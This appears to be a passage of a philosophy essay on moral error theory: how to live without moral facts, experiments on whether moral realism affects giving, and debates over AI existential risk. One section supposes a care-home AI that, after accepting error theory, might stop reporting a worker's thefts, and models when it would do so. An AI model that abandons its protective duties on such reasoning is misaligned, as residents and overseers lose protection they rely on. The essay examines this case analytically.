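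Abolitionists recommend that we give up moral talk. Isserow examines two arguments for this, one about morality's role in conflicts between people and one about its historical record. Two neighbours who disagree about a fence can split the cost, but once each thinks the other has violated his rights, a compromise looks like giving in to injustice. The obvious objection is that moral talk also prevents conflicts, as loyalty helps Tom and Dan. Abolitionists would have to show that it does more harm than good. As for the historical record, greed and fear can explain many of the wars fought in morality's name. Dines (2023), in *Ethics without errors*, also doubts that abolitionism is compatible with the error theory that motivates it. An abolitionist who complains that morality has caused terrible things can consistently mean only that he and his readers dislike them.

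Joyce, a fictionalist, recommends that people keep thinking and talking in moral terms as a kind of make-believe, and admit only when doing philosophy that the claims are untrue. In *The Myth of Morality* he compares this with a lazy man who wants to get fit and tells himself that he *must* do fifty sit-ups a day. The man knows that forty-nine would do almost as well, but if he dwelt on that, he would soon be doing thirty. Likewise, the thought that stealing is simply wrong might strengthen the resolve of someone who has good reasons of her own not to steal.

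Isserow objects that the make-believe either becomes real belief, in which case the fictionalist hasn't avoided error, or remains make-believe and can't do what moral belief does. The second problem seems more serious. An occasional lapse does little harm to the man doing sit-ups, but someone who could steal a fortune undetected has a strong incentive to remember that the wrongness of stealing is only a story.

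Conservationists such as Olson recommend keeping our moral beliefs in daily life and setting the error theory aside until we do philosophy. People seem capable of something like this. A man may know that his charming friend is a liar and still believe each story while the friend is telling it. Isserow thinks conservationism is the most promising of the four proposals and develops her own version of it. But the case of the thief is a problem for conservationism too. A person reflects on her principles most when following them would require a sacrifice, and that is when a conservationist most needs her to forget the theory. If she was brought up to be honest, she may act honestly out of habit, but then her belief in moral facts isn't what keeps her honest.

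The remaining option is to replace moral claims with claims free of the error. Error theorists could adopt Finlay's account of what "wrong" means as a proposal for how to use the word in future, so that "Karl's thefts are wrong" would come to mean that they frustrate ends we share. Moberger, who thinks Mackie recommended something similar, sees a practical difficulty, because we must first find out which moral judgments involve a claim to objectivity. He suspects Mackie would look at the speaker's own views about the nature of morality to settle this, but most speakers have never formed any.

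People may also miss the old word if the new one gives Karl no reason to stop stealing. If they begin to use the new word as though it did give him a reason, they are making the old error again. But a society that condemned and punished Karl in the new vocabulary might not notice much difference, since he was never persuaded by the old vocabulary either.

Dines uses the difficulty of these proposals as an argument against the error theory itself. He calls it the objection from loss, and its simplest version has two premises:

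1. If every moral claim is untrue, then thinking about life in ethical terms is in some way illegitimate.
2. Thinking about life in ethical terms is not illegitimate in any way.

It follows that some moral claims are true. Dines defends the second premise by arguing that we can't do without ethical thinking in practice. He prefers a local error theory, on which only some areas of moral thought are mistaken, as when a utilitarian denies that there are moral rights.

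Mackie would reject the first premise. If an ethical point of view can consist of attitudes and policies, a person can adopt one without asserting anything false, and there is nothing illegitimate about it. Error theorists who think that an ethical point of view has to include moral beliefs must instead reject the second premise and say that we may be unable to do without a set of false beliefs. That conclusion is unwelcome, but a belief can be false even if people need it.

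### Does doubt make people behave worse?

*Moral realism as moral motivation* (Young and Durwin, 2012) reports the best-known experiment on this question. Durwin collected donations near subway stations in greater Boston for a charity that helps poor children, and recorded 138 people who stopped to talk. Before describing the charity, he asked some of them whether they agreed that some things are just morally right or wrong, wherever you are from. He asked others whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so that there are no absolute right answers to moral questions. He asked the rest neither question. All but one of the people he asked said yes.

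People who had heard the realist question were twice as likely to donate as the others. The test statistics in the paper make it possible to work out the numbers:

| Question | People | Donors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | 46 | 23 | 50% |
| Antirealist | 45 | 11 | 24% |
| None | 47 | 11 | 23% |

Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, but the result depends on about a dozen extra donors. Durwin also knew what he hoped to find, and could have been more persuasive without meaning to be. Young and Durwin report the same basic pattern with canvassers who did not know the hypothesis.

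In their second experiment, 200 people recruited online said how much of a hypothetical $20 they would give to a charity of their choice. The 191 whose answers counted would have given an average of $9.86 after the realist question, $7.32 after an antirealist one and $6.17 after a question about online studies. However, the share who would have given anything was 80 per cent in the realist group and 90 per cent in each of the others. That difference may be due to chance, but the second experiment still did not reproduce the main result of the first, which concerned how many people gave.

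Even if we accept both results, they are evidence that a reminder of realism increases giving, not that doubting moral facts makes people less generous. In both experiments, people who had just agreed with the antirealist question gave about as much as people who had heard nothing about morality. The antirealist questions were also very different from the error theory. The online version said that each person must discover his or her own moral truths, whereas an error theorist thinks there are none to discover.

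A single question probably didn't change anyone's view of morality, since people readily agreed with either question. The realist one may just have made people embarrassed to refuse someone collecting for poor children a minute later.

No independent team seems to have repeated the donation experiment. Young and Durwin cite related earlier work in which people cheated less after a reminder of the Ten Commandments, and suggest that such reminders may have worked by bringing moral realism to mind. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior* reports that 19 laboratories, with 4,674 participants in total, could not reproduce that effect.

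Ordinary behaviour may be better evidence. In *Signaling (in)tolerance*, Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) take earlier research to show that people without philosophical training do not consistently treat moral questions as objectively true. If so, many people who keep promises and give to charity do so without a settled belief in objective moral facts. This doesn't show what would happen if a whole society became convinced of the error theory, which nobody has observed.

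We can't infer much from this about minds unlike ours. Young and Durwin suggest that belief in moral facts may influence behaviour by making people more afraid of punishment, more anxious to think well of themselves, or more connected to strangers who live under the same moral rules. A machine might have no fear of punishment, no self-image to protect and no sense of fellowship. Belief in moral facts might then have no effect on its behaviour, or might be its only restraint.

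### An AI that stops believing in moral facts

Suppose developers train an AI to manage the accounts of Karl's care home and to have moral concern for the residents. It notices the thefts and reports them. Later it reads Mackie and Olson and becomes convinced that nothing is right or wrong. Whether it keeps reporting thefts depends on why it reported them before.

| Why it reports the thefts | After it accepts the error theory |
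|---|---|
| It wants the residents to be safe and comfortable. | The motive remains, since the thefts still harm them. |
| It wants to do whatever is right, and thinks that reporting is right. | The motive has nothing left to aim at. |
| It is indignant at Karl for doing wrong. | The indignation may fade, though any sympathy for the residents need not. |
| It follows the home's rules because it was trained to. | The motive remains, since the rules still exist. |

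The AI can't conclude that its wish for the residents' comfort is a mistake, because a wish isn't a claim that something is true. It also doesn't matter that the wish came from training, just as someone who learns why natural selection made her hungry still wants lunch. The AI won't find a categorical reason to keep caring, but it will keep caring if it judges the matter by its existing wishes, as people usually do.

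The AI may give up its belief in moral facts only gradually, which we can represent by letting *p* be its credence that there are any. Suppose that reporting a theft would be worth 10 units to it if there were moral facts, that its direct concern for the residents adds *D* units, and that reporting costs it 3 units in terms of its other goals. It reports the theft if

10*p* + *D* − 3 > 0.

An AI with no direct concern stops reporting the theft when *p*, its credence in moral facts, falls below 30 per cent. An AI whose *D* is 5 reports it even when *p* is zero. If reporting had no downside, an AI without direct concern would report the theft as long as it had any credence in moral facts. Jacob Ross made a similar point in 2006 about theories on which nothing matters.

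The wording of a rule can matter as much as the strength of a motive. If an AI accepts moral error theory, the rule "never do anything wrong" no longer excludes any action, because the AI believes no action is wrong. If its rule is "do only what is morally permissible", and it agrees with most error theorists that nothing is permissible, the rule excludes every action, including doing nothing. The rule "never steal from the residents" still means what it did before.

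Developers would find it hard to tell these AIs apart by watching them work, because an AI that cares about the residents and an AI that cares only about doing right will both report Karl as long as they believe that stealing is wrong. A developer would have to see how each behaved after losing that belief. The wish to do right has an advantage, though, if there are moral facts after all. An AI with this wish could correct a mistake in its training, while an AI that cares directly about the wrong things might see no reason to change.

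Lu thinks an AI would have an ethics of its own only if it derived moral principles by its own reasoning, formed intentions based on them and revised them when it found inconsistencies. He says current language models do not do this. An AI that did might be more vulnerable to the error theory than one with a trained aversion to harming people, because its intentions would depend on its moral conclusions. It could still study what moral practices do, such as promote cooperation, and Lu counts this as moral reflection. But it would have a motive to follow those practices only if it wanted cooperation.

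Lu also considers whether developers should build a view about the nature of morality into AI systems. One option is to have the AI treat moral facts as facts about measurable wellbeing, such as health and happiness. He objects that this might not capture the full meaning of moral goodness. An error theorist would see this as an advantage, since she thinks the part left out is false. An AI that never believed in categorical reasons could not lose its concern for people by giving up that belief, though it would still need to want people to be healthy and happy.

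An AI can also be a useful moral adviser without caring about anything. Lu reports a proposal by Klincewicz and Frank that the least demanding way for people to accept an AI's moral advice is to combine fictionalism with the view that moral judgments need not motivate. A user could then treat the advice as a report of what is wrong according to the shared fiction. Such advice might help someone decide what to tell her sister, but it wouldn't show what the AI would do if it controlled the accounts.

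### Risk without moral facts

Calling superintelligent AI an existential risk suggests that the outcome would be bad. Müller and Cannon object that people who reject moral realism can only mean that it would be bad by their own ethics. As Häggström quotes them, such people would have to add that "In your ethics, this may be a positive outcome", and that there is no way even to discuss which position is better.

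Häggström calls this a straw man. He is highly sceptical about moral realism, yet says he discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost daily. He also cites Simon Blackburn, who thinks the words "it is true that" add nothing to a moral claim but is as certain as any realist that it is wrong to stomp on babies.

Häggström is right that people who disagree about ethics can still discuss it. They can look for inconsistencies in each other's views, correct factual mistakes and point out consequences that the other side hadn't considered. This often works because most people have a great deal in common. But an error theorist can't share Blackburn's certainty that stomping on babies is wrong. Blackburn is an expressivist, so he takes that claim to express an attitude and can assert it. The error theorist thinks it ascribes a property that nothing has, so she can say only that she firmly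 opposes stomping on babies and that nearly everyone else does too.

Much of the debate about AI doesn't depend on ethics. Häggström puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at roughly 10 per cent. Someone who would welcome human extinction could accept a similar estimate while disagreeing about whether to prevent extinction. But Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential for a *desirable* future, and estimating the probability of that requires some standard of what is desirable.

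Müller and Cannon's complaint does succeed against an error theorist who wants to tell the person who welcomes extinction that he is mistaken. She can oppose him, outvote him and keep him away from dangerous machines, but she can't say that he has overlooked a moral fact. A realist can, though saying so may have no more effect on him than on Karl.

Realism does not guarantee that extinction would be bad, either. Müller and Cannon admit that objective morality might prescribe the extinction of humanity, and say this would undermine the spirit of talking about existential risk. If it did, a realist who still wanted humanity to survive could call AI a risk only by the standard of what human beings want, which is the standard an error theorist already uses.
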